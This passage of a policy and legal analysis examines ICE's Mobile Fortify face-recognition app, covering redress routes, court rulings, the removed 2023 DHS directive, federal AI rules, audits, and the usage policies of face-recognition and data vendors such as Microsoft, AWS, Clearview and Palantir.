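A scan can also help a citizen. *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), a complaint against DHS by the State of Illinois and the City of Chicago, describes a Chicago man, Jesus Gutierrez, who told agents that he was a citizen but had no identification. The agents handcuffed him, put him in a car and scanned his face, then acknowledged that he was a citizen. The plaintiffs allege this "on information and belief", so they do not claim direct knowledge. If the account is right, the scan probably shortened his detention, although the agents could have scanned him before handcuffing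 him.

ICE also used to have a check before the stop. Officers filled in a Field Operations Worksheet with the target's name, appearance, home, occupation and criminal history. A supervisor had to approve it, and might notice an old address or a photo of the wrong man. According to the State of Illinois and the City of Chicago, ICE's deportation branch used the worksheet for almost every arrest until DHS dropped the practice without announcing it.

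The worksheet would not have helped bystanders, however. Nearly half of the roughly 550 people arrested in the first two weeks of Operation Midway Blitz, the 2025 campaign around Chicago, were people ICE had not been looking for.

### Complaints, stored records and the hotlist

DHS's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties takes complaints about the department's conduct. It can investigate and recommend changes, but it can't order ICE to release somebody or pay compensation. In March 2025 DHS moved to cut almost all of the office's staff, saying the office obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, DHS said it would still carry out the office's legally required duties. A complaint may therefore get an answer, but probably too late to help someone in detention.

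The Privacy Act lets citizens and green-card holders ask an agency to amend an inaccurate record. Other immigrants generally have no such right under the Act, and agencies can exempt many law-enforcement files. The man from Texas would also have to explain what he wants amended. The stranger's deportation order and the photo from the street may both be accurate. The error is the link between them, and he may not know the stranger's name.

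The DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program is a separate route for travellers who have problems at airports and borders. It could help someone misidentified in a street stop if the mistake later causes trouble on a flight. But DHS designed the program for travel screening, and no public information shows that its staff can correct the original match.

The "Fortify the Border Hotlist" is even harder to challenge. DHS has not published a way for people to ask whether they are on it, a standard for adding names or a process for removing them. A person could be listed correctly, then win their immigration case or naturalise, and stay on the list because nobody updated it. A useful removal process would have to delete the name from every copy, including any that local police search through their version of the app. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, summarising a June 2026 report on that version,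 notes that it was unclear whether anyone could challenge a wrong match or audit the data.

Confirming that a name is on the list could warn a fugitive, so DHS has a reason for some secrecy. It could still accept requests from anyone, check the photos and records, and correct mistakes without disclosing who is listed.

### The immigration judge

If ICE starts a deportation case against the man, it has to prove to an immigration judge that he is not a citizen. A birth certificate or a fingerprint comparison should expose the error. He may have to get this evidence while in detention and without a lawyer, but the judge at least hears both sides.

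The stranger's deportation order could prevent that hearing, because ICE can generally carry out a final order without going back to a judge. The man is therefore less likely to get a hearing if the file the app wrongly returns is a more serious one. Without a hearing, his main protection is the fingerprints taken after his arrest. If ICE ignores them, his lawyer can ask a federal court to order his release.

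An immigration judge also has limited power to respond to an unlawful stop. The Supreme Court decided in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that courts generally don't have to exclude illegally obtained evidence from deportation hearings, and that an illegal arrest is not grounds for suppressing a person's identity. So an immigrant whom the app correctly identifies after an unlawful stop will usually still face deportation. Someone the app misidentifies can have the case dismissed, but the judge can't order CBP to correct its records.

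### Suing for damages

A federal court can award money to someone who was misidentified, but the mistake alone is often not enough to win. In *Hill v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of a man whom police reasonably mistook for someone they had grounds to arrest. A court following that case would ask whether an officer could reasonably rely on the app's match. The app's error rate and the officer's instructions, neither of which DHS has published, would therefore become evidence.

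Since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), a case about a Border Patrol agent, courts have almost always refused to let people sue individual federal immigration officers for damages over constitutional violations. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets a person sue the government instead for wrongs such as false arrest, after filing a claim with the agency.

A person may have no case if the wrong record merely sits in a database. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or other serious criminals because their names resembled names on a government list. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages over the alerts because the company had sent their reports to businesses. The others could not, because nobody outside the company had seen their alerts. Someone whom ICE detains because of a false match has a much clearer injury than someone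 whose photo CBP has filed under the wrong name without telling anyone.

Illinois tried to fill part of this gap with a law that lets people sue civil immigration officers. The federal government has challenged that law, along with another against civil immigration arrests at courthouses. *Feds Fight Illinois' Bid To End Suit Over Immigrant Protections* (Bott, 2026) reports the government's argument that both laws unconstitutionally regulate federal enforcement and cause it a "sovereign injury". In August 2026 Judge David Dugan refused to dismiss the challenge. The ruling only lets the case proceed and did not strike down either law, although Law & Crime wrote that it gave ICE further leeway.

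### The 2023 directive

In September 2023 DHS issued Directive 026-11, which set department-wide rules for face recognition. It barred officers from using a match as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement action. It also required thorough testing for bias and assigned the DHS Privacy Office, the civil rights office and the chief information officer's staff to review every new and existing use. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies* quotes a further promise not to use the technology for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring".

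The directive also let US citizens opt out only of uses outside law enforcement, such as a photo at an airport gate. A citizen stopped on the street could not have used that clause to refuse a Mobile Fortify scan.

The ban on acting on a match alone would have helped more, although an officer could satisfy it fairly easily. The officer in the Oregon case also cited the woman's language and companions, so the match was not formally the only ground. A stricter rule would require a second piece of evidence about the person's identity, such as a fingerprint.

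Central review was probably the directive's best protection, because it came before anyone was scanned. It also produced evidence. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* describes a report, required by the directive, that reviewed the performance of eight priority uses. Reviewers used direct tests, operating statistics and outside results, and compared demographic groups where possible. A ninth review, of Mobile Fortify, could have resolved many of the questions about its accuracy.

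The directive disappeared from the DHS website in February 2025, the month that appears on one version of Mobile Fortify's privacy form. It is less clear whether and when DHS formally rescinded it. The State of Illinois and the City of Chicago write that DHS did so on or before 14 February, but the Immigration Policy Tracking Project found the directive still online that day and gone shortly afterwards. Both can be right, because an agency can cancel a rule before it updates a web page. DHS now marks the page as archived. WIRED found that DHS removed its department-wide limits before approving the app, so it is much more likely that DHS rescinded the directive than that the page disappeared by accident.

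### What applies now

DHS has also given its agencies more control over their own privacy reviews. The department's central Privacy Office used to review every agency's forms, but the privacy offices of CBP and ICE now make more of the decisions themselves. ICE's office approved the form for the local police app. These offices may know the technology better, but they answer to the leaders who want it used.

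The airport system behind Mobile Fortify received far more public scrutiny than the street app itself. CBP published privacy assessments for successive phases of testing the airport system, then a consolidated 49-page assessment in November 2018. For Mobile Fortify, the public has only the short Privacy Threshold Analysis. The State of Illinois and the City of Chicago write that DHS relied on earlier assessments apparently meant for other technologies, and that it had identified no policy limiting or governing the app's use.

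No public replacement for Directive 026-11 is known. The Constitution and the immigration statutes still bind officers, and the general rules on federal AI still bind DHS. Some older DHS commitments may also survive. When it announced the directive, DHS (2023) also promised not to build AI systems that support decisions based on "inappropriate" consideration of race, national origin and other traits. The word "inappropriate" leaves the department considerable discretion, and the commitment does not cover how far an officer should trust a match.

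### The rules for high-impact AI

The federal AI rules are set out in M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it under conditions close to real use and assess its likely effects. It must monitor the system after deployment, train the people who use it, and keep a human accountable. It must also seek feedback from users and the public and, where appropriate, offer affected people a prompt human review and an appeal.

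An agency that can't inspect a vendor's software still has to test it, for example by submitting sample cases and checking the answers. ICE can therefore test NEC's software without a direct contract with the company.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Immigration enforcement could plausibly fit the second ground. But a waiver must be recorded and reported to the budget office, so an agency does not obtain one just by leaving a required test unfinished.

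DHS's public inventory gives these answers for the main tools:

| Tool | High-impact? | Testing and monitoring | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify (ICE entry, January 2026) | Yes | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| Hurricane Score | Yes | Reported as done | Ruled out |
| ELITE | No | Not reported | Not reported |

The January entry for Mobile Fortify predates the April 2026 deadline. DHS has since completed most of the safeguard sections in its inventory, and the budget office could ask for the tests that support those answers. The man who was wrongly matched can't use the memo to demand them, because a memo of this kind gives individuals no right to sue.

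DHS gives three possible reasons for not allowing appeals against the Hurricane Score: law, operational limits and government guidance. These need different remedies. Congress would have to change a statute, while ICE could remove an operational limit by assigning somebody to read appeals. The dispute over ELITE starts earlier, with ICE's decision that the tool is not high-impact. The memo leaves that decision largely to the agency.

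### Audits

An auditor can examine thousands of scans, including those of people who never knew they had been scanned. In early 2026, two Democratic senators asked DHS's inspector general to investigate how ICE and CBP use biometric and surveillance data, Biometric Update reported. In February, the inspector general opened an audit of how DHS collects, shares and protects such data. An audit with that scope could establish whether CBP keeps street photos longer than it should, or who else can search them, but it would not necessarily measure how often matches are wrong.

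An earlier review by the inspector general, published in January 2025, covered DHS's overall management of AI. It made 20 recommendations for better oversight, including oversight of privacy and civil rights. DHS agreed to them, but within two months it was dismantling its civil rights office.

The most useful official count of citizens affected by immigration enforcement comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. It found in 2021 that ICE had arrested 674 potential US citizens, detained 121 and deported 70 between October 2014 and March 2020. They are described as "potential" citizens because ICE's data did not always establish whether somebody was a citizen. The GAO also found that ICE did not systematically track its officers' citizenship investigations, so the true number could be higher. The count predates Mobile Fortify, so it can't show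 whether the app has changed how often such arrests happen. A new count for 2025 and 2026 that recorded whether officers had scanned each person would help to answer that.

Lawsuits can also force the government to hand over evidence, though slowly. Law360's *Fed. Gov't Held In Contempt By Judge Over ICE Phone Data* reports that a California judge in a case about immigration arrests fined the government $500 a day for failing to copy the contents of agents' phones as ordered. Agents' messages might show what they thought of a match, but the copies would probably not contain the scan itself, because Mobile Fortify leaves nothing on the phone. A plaintiff who wants the photo, the candidate and the score has to ask for CBP's records.

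### Illinois and Chicago against DHS

Illinois and Chicago brought the broadest challenge to the app on 12 January 2026. They sued over the whole Chicago operation, including patrols, arrests and tear gas, with a separate section on the face scans under the name "Biometric Scanning Policy". One of their examples seems to be the stop in a widely seen video of two young cyclists. According to the complaint, that stop happened near a high school in Aurora, west of Chicago, around 10 October 2025, and the boy whom agents scanned was 16.

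The plaintiffs mainly argue that DHS is collecting biometrics in ways Congress has not authorised. Federal statutes let DHS collect them from visa applicants and at entry and exit points. Away from the border, the plaintiffs say, DHS may collect them from immigrants only after starting a deportation case, so agents may not scan a pedestrian to decide whether to start one.

The statute on deportation cases requires the government to photograph and fingerprint people aged 14 or over once proceedings begin. The plaintiffs' argument has a weakness here, because this requirement doesn't obviously forbid officers from doing so earlier, especially as another part of the same law lets them question a person they believe to be a noncitizen. The argument is stronger on citizens and the 15-year storage, because a power to question suspected noncitizens doesn't readily justify keeping a citizen's photo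 after the question has been answered.

Illinois also relies on its own constitution, which protects people against "invasions of privacy" as well as unreasonable searches. The state's supreme court has required some individual suspicion before a grand jury can demand a person's fingerprints or presence in a lineup. By that standard, an Illinois police officer could not lawfully scan whoever rides past. Applying that standard to federal agents is much harder, because states generally cannot regulate how federal officers do their work.

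In February Judge Sara Ellis let the plaintiffs join a protective order from a related Chicago case so they could receive evidence from that case under restrictions on disclosure. The government moved to dismiss the plaintiffs' case on 16 March, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction and the complaint stated no valid claim. In October Ellis quashed the plaintiffs' subpoena to an immigrant rights group in California, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.

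On 30 November 2026 Ellis dismissed the complaint for lack of standing, which requires a plaintiff to show an injury that the court can remedy. Many agents had left Illinois before the state sued, and the large return of agents that it feared in 2026 had not happened, leaving only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct". Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) adds that an appeals court had thrown out an earlier order by Ellis on agents' use of force, which made her doubt that the state could obtain an injunction.

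Ellis wrote that she "does not condone" the government's conduct, and the dismissal does not establish that the scans were lawful. The plaintiffs may file again by 1 February 2027. Ellis advised them to focus on policies in which they have "a direct interest" and for which they can show "active enforcement" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*).

The scanning claim meets half of that advice fairly well, because officers were still using Mobile Fortify in 2026 and CBP still holds the photos it took in Chicago. Illinois would have trouble showing a direct interest, because agents scanned residents and a state generally can't sue the federal government on their behalf. It might do better with evidence that agents scanned state employees at work, or that the scans cost it money. A resident like Gutierrez could bring a narrower case about his own stored photo and would probably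 have less trouble with standing.

### Whether a face scan is a search

The Supreme Court has not decided whether scanning a face in public is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Officers, like anyone else, may look at pedestrians and recognise them, and the government can cite *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), in which the Court reasoned that people cannot expect their voice or face to be a mystery to the world.

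Stanley answers that taking a unique identifier from a face is more like taking a fingerprint and should follow the same rules. A scan can bring up a government file with information, such as travel history, that an officer can't learn by looking at a stranger. The Court showed some sympathy for similar reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it required a warrant for long-term phone location records even though people move about in public.

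Courts could treat the scan as a fingerprint and still allow the app. In *Hayes v. Florida* (1985), the Court held that police could not take a man to the station for fingerprinting without probable cause, but suggested that they might briefly take his prints on the spot if they had reasonable suspicion. By that reasoning, ICE could scan someone it had good reason to stop, but not everyone at a bus stop. Whether it could keep the photo for a long time would be a separate question.

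Courts can also avoid deciding whether the scan is a search by examining the stop, since holding a person still for a photo is a seizure either way. In California, Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong issued an injunction on 23 October 2026 requiring agents in Los Angeles and six surrounding counties to have reasonable suspicion before they detain anyone. The government has appealed. *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the judge found a "mountain of evidence" that agents did not follow their training, including accounts of agents disregarding Latino citizens' attempts to prove their citizenship.

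That evidence bears on an assumption made earlier in the same dispute. In September 2025 the Supreme Court paused a previous order by Frimpong without giving reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, assumed that officers promptly release people they find to be citizens. If officers instead ignore proof of citizenship, the stops are more intrusive than he assumed, and a wrong match makes them worse.

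### Whether a match can justify an arrest

An immigration officer can arrest someone without a warrant only with probable cause to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant. A face match can bring up a record that bears on whether the person is in the country unlawfully, but by itself it provides almost no evidence that the person is likely to escape. A correct match to an accurate record could therefore still lead to an unlawful arrest.

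DHS has claimed more latitude than this. In autumn 2025 it announced that it uses "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard, to make arrests, and that the Supreme Court had vindicated it. But the order it relied on concerned brief stops. Within weeks, federal judges in Washington, D.C., and Colorado found that agents were making warrantless arrests without meeting the legal requirements. Police1's *Md. federal judge restricts ICE warrantless arrests* (2026) reported in December that a Maryland judge had restricted such arrests in a preliminary injunction. These decisions all limit what an officer may do after a scan, but none is a ruling on face recognition.

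The Oregon ruling comes closest to addressing how much weight a match deserves. According to Biometric Update, the judge observed that officers knew only that the woman was a possible match to people already in the system. He did not set a general rule.

Illinois and Chicago allege that agents carried blank warrant forms and completed them during arrests, and that they arrested at least fifteen Illinois residents this way. If the name on the form comes from the app, the warrant repeats any mistake the app made, and a lawyer reading the file later might take the warrant for separate confirmation of the person's identity.

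The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) concerns a Mr Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, whom police matched to an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of the state. He alleges that an officer seeking a warrant left out the poor quality of the probe image, licence-plate data suggesting that his vehicles had not been in the area, and physical features that differed from the suspect's. He argues that no reasonable magistrate would have found probable cause with those facts included. These are one side's claims, but the argument is sound in principle, because probable cause depends on everything the officer knows, including reasons to doubt the match. When an officer makes a street arrest without a warrant, no magistrate reviews the evidence first, so the officer has to weigh those reasons alone.

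### Bills in Congress and state laws

Democrats in Congress proposed two bills in early 2026. Thompson's bill would confine Mobile Fortify and the local police app to ports of entry, where CBP's system began and where face recognition has been tested most. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, from Senator Markey and others, would bar ICE and CBP from using face recognition at all, including for airport checks that work well for many travellers. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

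DHS says Mobile Fortify is lawful under its existing powers and operates under privacy oversight. The power to question suspected noncitizens partly supports the legal claim, and no court ruling described here has barred the app. The oversight claim is weaker because DHS removed its face recognition directive and ICE began using the app before finishing its own tests.

State laws apply more easily to private companies and local police than to federal agents. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, often called the strictest in the country, applies to companies. A 2024 Maryland law bars police from using a face match to establish probable cause without other, independently obtained evidence. It would not bind an ICE officer in Baltimore. It might bind a local officer who used ICE's app there, but federal law treats officers working under a 287(g) agreement as federal ones for some purposes,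 and a court would have to decide which rule prevails.

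## What face recognition and data vendors forbid

A vendor's usage policy can restrict an officer even where the law does not. If a company forbids street scans and an agency runs them anyway, the company can end the service without waiting for Congress or a judge. But the person being scanned usually can't enforce the policy, because the contract is between the company and the agency.

Suppose an ICE officer photographs a stranger on the street. The software returns the name of somebody with a deportation order, and the officer detains the stranger on that result alone. Microsoft's rules seem to forbid the scan. Clearview AI's rules allow the scan but not the detention, and Amazon's ban on police use doesn't apply to ICE. For Microsoft and Amazon the case is hypothetical, because Mobile Fortify uses NEC's software. NEC's published principles guide its own staff and don't settle whether ICE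 may scan or detain the stranger this way.

### Microsoft: police, mobile cameras and consent

In June 2020 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to American police departments (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Version 2.0 of Microsoft's code of conduct for customers of its AI services, dated 1 April 2025, still bars face recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States".

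This ban would stop a city police officer working under a 287(g) agreement, and the words "by or for" mean that a federal agency could not run the search on the city's behalf. On its own, the ban would not stop a soldier or the ICE officer, who works for a federal agency. It is less clear whether the ban covers a sheriff's office, which does police work but isn't called a police department.

A separate, much broader ban covers real-time face recognition on mobile cameras by "any law enforcement globally" to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft gives body-worn and dashboard cameras as examples but says the list is not complete. A phone used on a street meets both the camera and setting conditions, but ICE could still argue that its searches are not "real-time", a term the code does not define. The officer takes one still photo and waits a few seconds for an answer, and British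 police, for instance, treat phone searches as separate from live video.

That argument would probably not help, because the code also bars "real-time or near real-time identification" of a person from biometric or other personal data without valid consent. An answer within seconds is surely near real-time, and nobody can validly consent to a scan they can't refuse. The rule applies to every customer, so it would cover soldiers as well as immigration officers.

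Microsoft lets some approved customers identify people by their faces, but the bans on street use contain no exception for them. Microsoft's code also requires "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that could seriously affect someone's legal position or human rights, but it sets no minimum similarity score. It forbids customers to build face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet, which is roughly how Clearview built its own.

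### Amazon: "police departments" and "criminal investigations"

Amazon sells a face comparison tool called Rekognition through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In a May 2026 copy of its service terms, AWS describes a moratorium on use of the tool "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations". The moratorium exempts searches for missing people.

The ICE officer falls outside both parts of that wording, because ICE is not a police department in the ordinary sense and deportation is a civil matter. The limit to criminal investigations also weakens the ban for local police, since a city officer who scanned somebody only to check their immigration status arguably would not be conducting one.

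Amazon itself has read the moratorium narrowly. After the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, an Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. That position is defensible because the FBI is not usually called a police department and not every use of Rekognition compares faces.

AWS has further rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. If an action could affect someone's civil liberties, a trained person must make the decision after an "independent examination of the identification evidence". Agencies must also publish a description of how they use face recognition and what safeguards they have. They need an independent review, such as a court order, before they conduct sustained surveillance of a specific person, unless there is a threat of death or serious harm.

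These rules would probably not cover the ICE officer either. AWS defines a law enforcement agency as one whose main work is "criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution". Most American police forces don't prosecute, so a literal reading would exclude nearly all of them, which can't be what AWS intended. But even under a generous reading, the rules apply only to criminal investigations. ICE's investigative branch might have to follow them in a smuggling case, but its deportation officers would not have to in a street stop.

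Even if the rules applied, they might not prevent the detention. The clause does not require evidence from outside the search, such as a fingerprint or document, so a trained officer who compared the two photos before acting could say that he had examined the evidence independently. The laboratory experiments suggest that looking at the photos again is a fairly weak safeguard.

Amazon recommends a similarity threshold for police use of face recognition but does not require one. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* advises 99 per cent and warns that even this does not guarantee a match. It also advises officers to use the results only to narrow the field of possible matches. But customers choose their own setting, and AWS suggests that 80 per cent may be acceptable for a personal photo collection. An agency that used 80 per cent on the street would be going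 against AWS's advice but would not be breaking a rule about thresholds.

### Clearview: a match is only a lead

Clearview's terms of service of 6 March 2026 are public because the City of North Port, Florida, attached them to its *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026). Clearview accepts only government agencies and their contractors as customers. The permitted purposes include law enforcement, national security and intelligence, and the definition of an authorised reseller also mentions military operations. ICE, the Border Patrol and the army could all qualify as customers.

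Clearview provides search results "solely as an investigative lead" and requires customers to verify them independently before relying on them "for any legal purpose". It also says its product is not meant to be the only source for establishing or confirming a person's identity.

The ICE officer in the example would break this rule, because he detained the stranger based on the match without verifying anything. He might reply that a short stop for questions is part of verification. That could excuse holding the stranger for a few minutes to ask for a name and documents, but not taking them to a detention centre.

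Clearview's rule is stricter than the one in the DHS directive that disappeared in 2025. An officer could satisfy the DHS rule by citing any second reason for suspicion, but Clearview requires verification of the information itself. Hearing a woman speak Spanish, for example, does not verify that she is the woman in a photo.

The conditions also require a supervisor to authorise every use, although a standing instruction might be enough. Users must complete training first, and they may not use the product to discriminate or violate anyone's civil rights. They may not upload photos of people they know to be under 16, but there are wide exceptions. One covers conduct that the user believes in good faith may break a federal, state or local law, so an officer who suspected a 15-year-old of an immigration offence could probably rely on it.

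Clearview's terms of service set no minimum similarity score and guarantee no accuracy, but in a sales affidavit in the same packet the company claims accuracy above 99 per cent "across all demographics". According to a footnote, this refers to NIST tests from June 2024. The one-to-many results come from NIST's "investigative" setting, which has no threshold, so they do not measure how often the software returns a stranger when the right person is not in the gallery.

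ICE may have negotiated a looser or tighter rule, because an order form prevails over these standard terms when the two conflict.

### NEC, Palantir and the data brokers

NEC's *AI and Human Rights* describes company principles that guide employees to treat privacy and human rights as the highest priority, and a compliance committee that oversees the work. In a statement about its work on a DHS biometric database, NEC (2022) said it follows the laws of each country where it does business. Neither commitment specifies when a customer may scan a stranger. Obeying the law also adds little protection when people's faces are scanned in public, because the law on such scans is unsettled. NEC's contract with CBP could contain a stricter rule, and that contract would decide the test case.

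Palantir contributes before a street scan, through the address scores in ELITE. Its standard terms, available on a British government marketplace in a copy dated January 2026, are not the ICE contract. In them, Palantir (2026) makes the customer solely responsible for using the service lawfully and for the accuracy and legality of its data. Under these terms, the agency would be responsible if an old address sent officers to the wrong flat. The terms also refer customers to a separate list of "Use Case Restrictions", so the acceptable-use section does not by itself show everything Palantir forbids.

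In a letter to the EFF dated 6 March, Palantir (2026) wrote that ELITE is intended to find likely addresses for "specific individuals", such as people with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. It denied that the tool is for finding places where many potential detainees might live. The Oregon officer's testimony about looking for "a more dense population" contradicts this as a description of actual use. Both accounts could still be sincere, because officers can use a map for a purpose its designer didn't intend. A published contract term would show whether Palantir required the narrower use or only intended it.

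The data brokers supply records rather than face matches. Thomson Reuters' CLEAR is one of the reported sources for ELITE. For court records in CLEAR, the company's *Supplier Additional Terms & Disclaimers* requires "a lawful and appropriate use" within the customer's business or profession, and warns that an arrest does not prove that somebody broke the law. "Appropriate" could in principle rule out some lawful uses, but an immigration agency would say that finding people to deport is its profession. LexisNexis sells similar records, but its terms would matter less to the test case because the 2025 manuals for Mobile Fortify listed LexisNexis data as not "currently" supported.

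### The terms compared

| Vendor and document | Bars face identification by police? | Reaches immigration agencies and the military? | Human review or minimum threshold? | Who checks? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, code of April 2025 | Yes, for US state and local police | Yes, through the bans on mobile cameras and on identification without consent | Human oversight; no minimum score | Customer's own controls; abuse reports to Microsoft | Loss of access, at Microsoft's discretion |
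| AWS, terms of May 2026 | Only police departments in criminal investigations | No | Trained person decides in criminal investigations; 99% only recommended | AWS may ask for information; abuse reports | Removal of content, suspension or closure |
| Clearview AI, terms of March 2026 | No | No; government agencies are its market | Independent verification; no minimum score | Customer's administrator; audit if Clearview suspects misuse | Suspension or termination, without refund |
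| Palantir, standard terms of January 2026 | Not in the acceptable-use section; separate restrictions apply | Same | Not in the acceptable-use section | Customer monitors its own accounts | Termination if a serious breach continues 30 days after notice |
| Thomson Reuters, CLEAR court-records clause | No | No | Only a warning about arrest records | Not stated in the clause | Not stated in the clause |
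| NEC, company principles | Principles address staff, not customers | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | NEC's committee oversees its own staff | Depends on the contract |

### Who would notice a breach

Clearview leaves most of the checking for misuse to the agency that runs the searches. Each customer appoints an administrator, who can see every user's search history and must report violations to Clearview. In North Port, the administrator is a commander in the police department. A commander knows the cases and may spot an odd search quickly, but also has a reason not to report the department to its supplier.

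Clearview records when and how often people search, so it could see a sudden jump to a thousand searches a day. If it suspects misuse or receives a complaint, the customer must cooperate with an audit. But its records would not show whether an officer asked for a passport before he put someone in a van. Clearview also does not promise to act on a complaint, since it may take "any (or no) action" that it considers appropriate.

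Under its August 2025 terms, AWS can ask customers for information to verify that they are following the rules (AWS (2025)). Its enforcement procedure mainly concerns stored content. AWS notifies the customer of a problem, allows two business days to fix it, and may then block the material or suspend services. This procedure suits illegal files better than wrongful arrests, because a wrongful arrest leaves no content to remove.

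Palantir relies on what it calls an "indelible audit log", which records every interaction with its software. Such a log could be excellent evidence of which officer opened a file, when, and what the address score was. It could not show what happened at the door, and it helps only if someone with the power to act reads it. Palantir writes that its software helps support investigations of misuse, but its letter does not report the result of any such investigation at ICE.

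Losing access is a serious penalty for an agency that depends on a product, but it doesn't directly help the person who was wrongly detained. Clearview also caps its liability under the contract at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. In the first year of North Port's new subscription, the cap would be $11,400.

### Customers that vendors cut off, limited or kept

The clearest recent case of a large cloud company enforcing its terms involves a foreign military. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, saying that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's data. The case shows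 that a vendor can limit a military customer's services without ending the whole relationship, though it did not involve face recognition or immigration. It also suggests that enforcement can depend heavily on journalists, since Microsoft acted after a press report.

Flock Safety, an American company that sells licence-plate cameras, paused pilot programmes with CBP and ICE's investigative branch in August 2025. Illinois officials had found that CBP could search plate data from the state, and Illinois law restricts sharing such data for immigration enforcement. The company was therefore responding to a legal problem as well as to criticism.

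A pause of this kind may not stop a local officer with an account from searching on a federal agent's behalf. Clearview's terms partly address this problem by barring users from running searches for unlicensed colleagues in the same organisation, unless the order form allows it. The clause does not mention requests from another agency, and it may exist mainly to sell more licences.

Other vendors have kept or extended their enforcement business. In August 2026 North Port announced plans to renew its police department's Clearview subscription for two years. The city justified skipping competition on the usual ground that only one company offers the product. Clearview offered a 60 per cent discount on the first year, after which the price rises to $28,500.

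Thomson Reuters won ICE's $125 million monitoring contract in September. Wilkinson reports that more than 50 companies answered ICE's initial inquiry, but later changes to the requirements left only Thomson Reuters. ICE planned to award the contract without competition, withdrew that plan in August after feedback from the industry, and then received a single offer. DHS was already the company's largest federal customer, spending $71.7 million, including $61.1 million from ICE. That business gives Thomson Reuters a strong financial reason to interpret "appropriate use" generously.

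Palantir also kept working for ICE after the agency renewed the ImmigrationOS contract in 2025. The company told the EFF that it has served administrations of both parties for two decades and regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values, but it did not name any customer it had refused. It has no contract with CBP, but it did not describe this as a refusal and wrote that its software could be useful to the agency.

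### Who should set the limits

Vendors often argue that elected governments should decide how police use these tools. AWS compares the confidence threshold for a face match to an oven's temperature, and considers it reasonable for the government to specify the setting. Amazon told Computer Weekly that governments should regulate face recognition and offered to help write the rules. Palantir similarly argues that companies should support democratic institutions regardless of political orientation.

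This position is reasonable because voters can't remove the people who write Microsoft's rules, as they can a government. A company can also change its policy quickly, and a few large suppliers could in effect decide which lawful policies an elected government can carry out. A statute would apply to every vendor, including those with no restrictions of their own, and could give people who are wrongly detained a right to sue.

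But the argument depends on the government having set limits. When EPIC and other groups objected to how much weight ICE gives a match, the most recent DHS policy they could cite was the directive the department had already removed. Without a public rule, a vendor that defers to the government leaves the limits to the agency that bought its product.

Critics add that private contracts can help agencies avoid existing limits. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Jason Koebler of 404 Media argues that surveillance contractors do things the government would need a warrant to do itself. His argument is most persuasive for information that a company gathers and sells, such as a person's movements. It applies less to Mobile Fortify, which searches photos the government already holds.

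Secrecy is a more general problem. Palantir told the EFF that contractual and security restrictions limit how specific it can be. The EFF replied that the company had not meaningfully engaged with its questions about racial profiling, and cited a finding that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people who had no criminal record or removal order. That figure does not establish that Palantir's software led officers to any of these people, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask for the contract terms and a summary of the audit logs, which could show whether officers use ELITE only for the people Palantir describes.

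A vendor with a limited view of how customers use its product is less able to enforce its policy or give reliable assurances. If Palantir can't tell how officers choose a neighbourhood, it can't enforce a rule against choosing by density, and it can't reliably promise that nobody does. Security may justify withholding some operational details, but ICE could at least publish the usage rules it has accepted from its vendors, as North Port did with Clearview's terms of service before renewing a subscription that costs $11,400 in its first year.

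## What AI model developers forbid, and the dispute with the Pentagon

Large language models can do many of the tasks that support an identity check. ICE's ELITE tool already uses them to find addresses in warrants and rap sheets. A general-purpose model can also read an identity card, summarise an immigration file or link one person's records across several databases.

In July 2025, the American developers Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) each signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal work. The dispute is the most prominent test so far of whether a developer can enforce its usage policy against a government customer, though it was not about immigration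 enforcement.

### Public rules and government terms

Each company publishes rules for ordinary customers. Anthropic's September 2025 rules were the most specific about policing. They barred customers from tracking a person's location or communications without consent, and gave face recognition and predictive policing as examples. Police could still use Claude for office work such as summarising documents.

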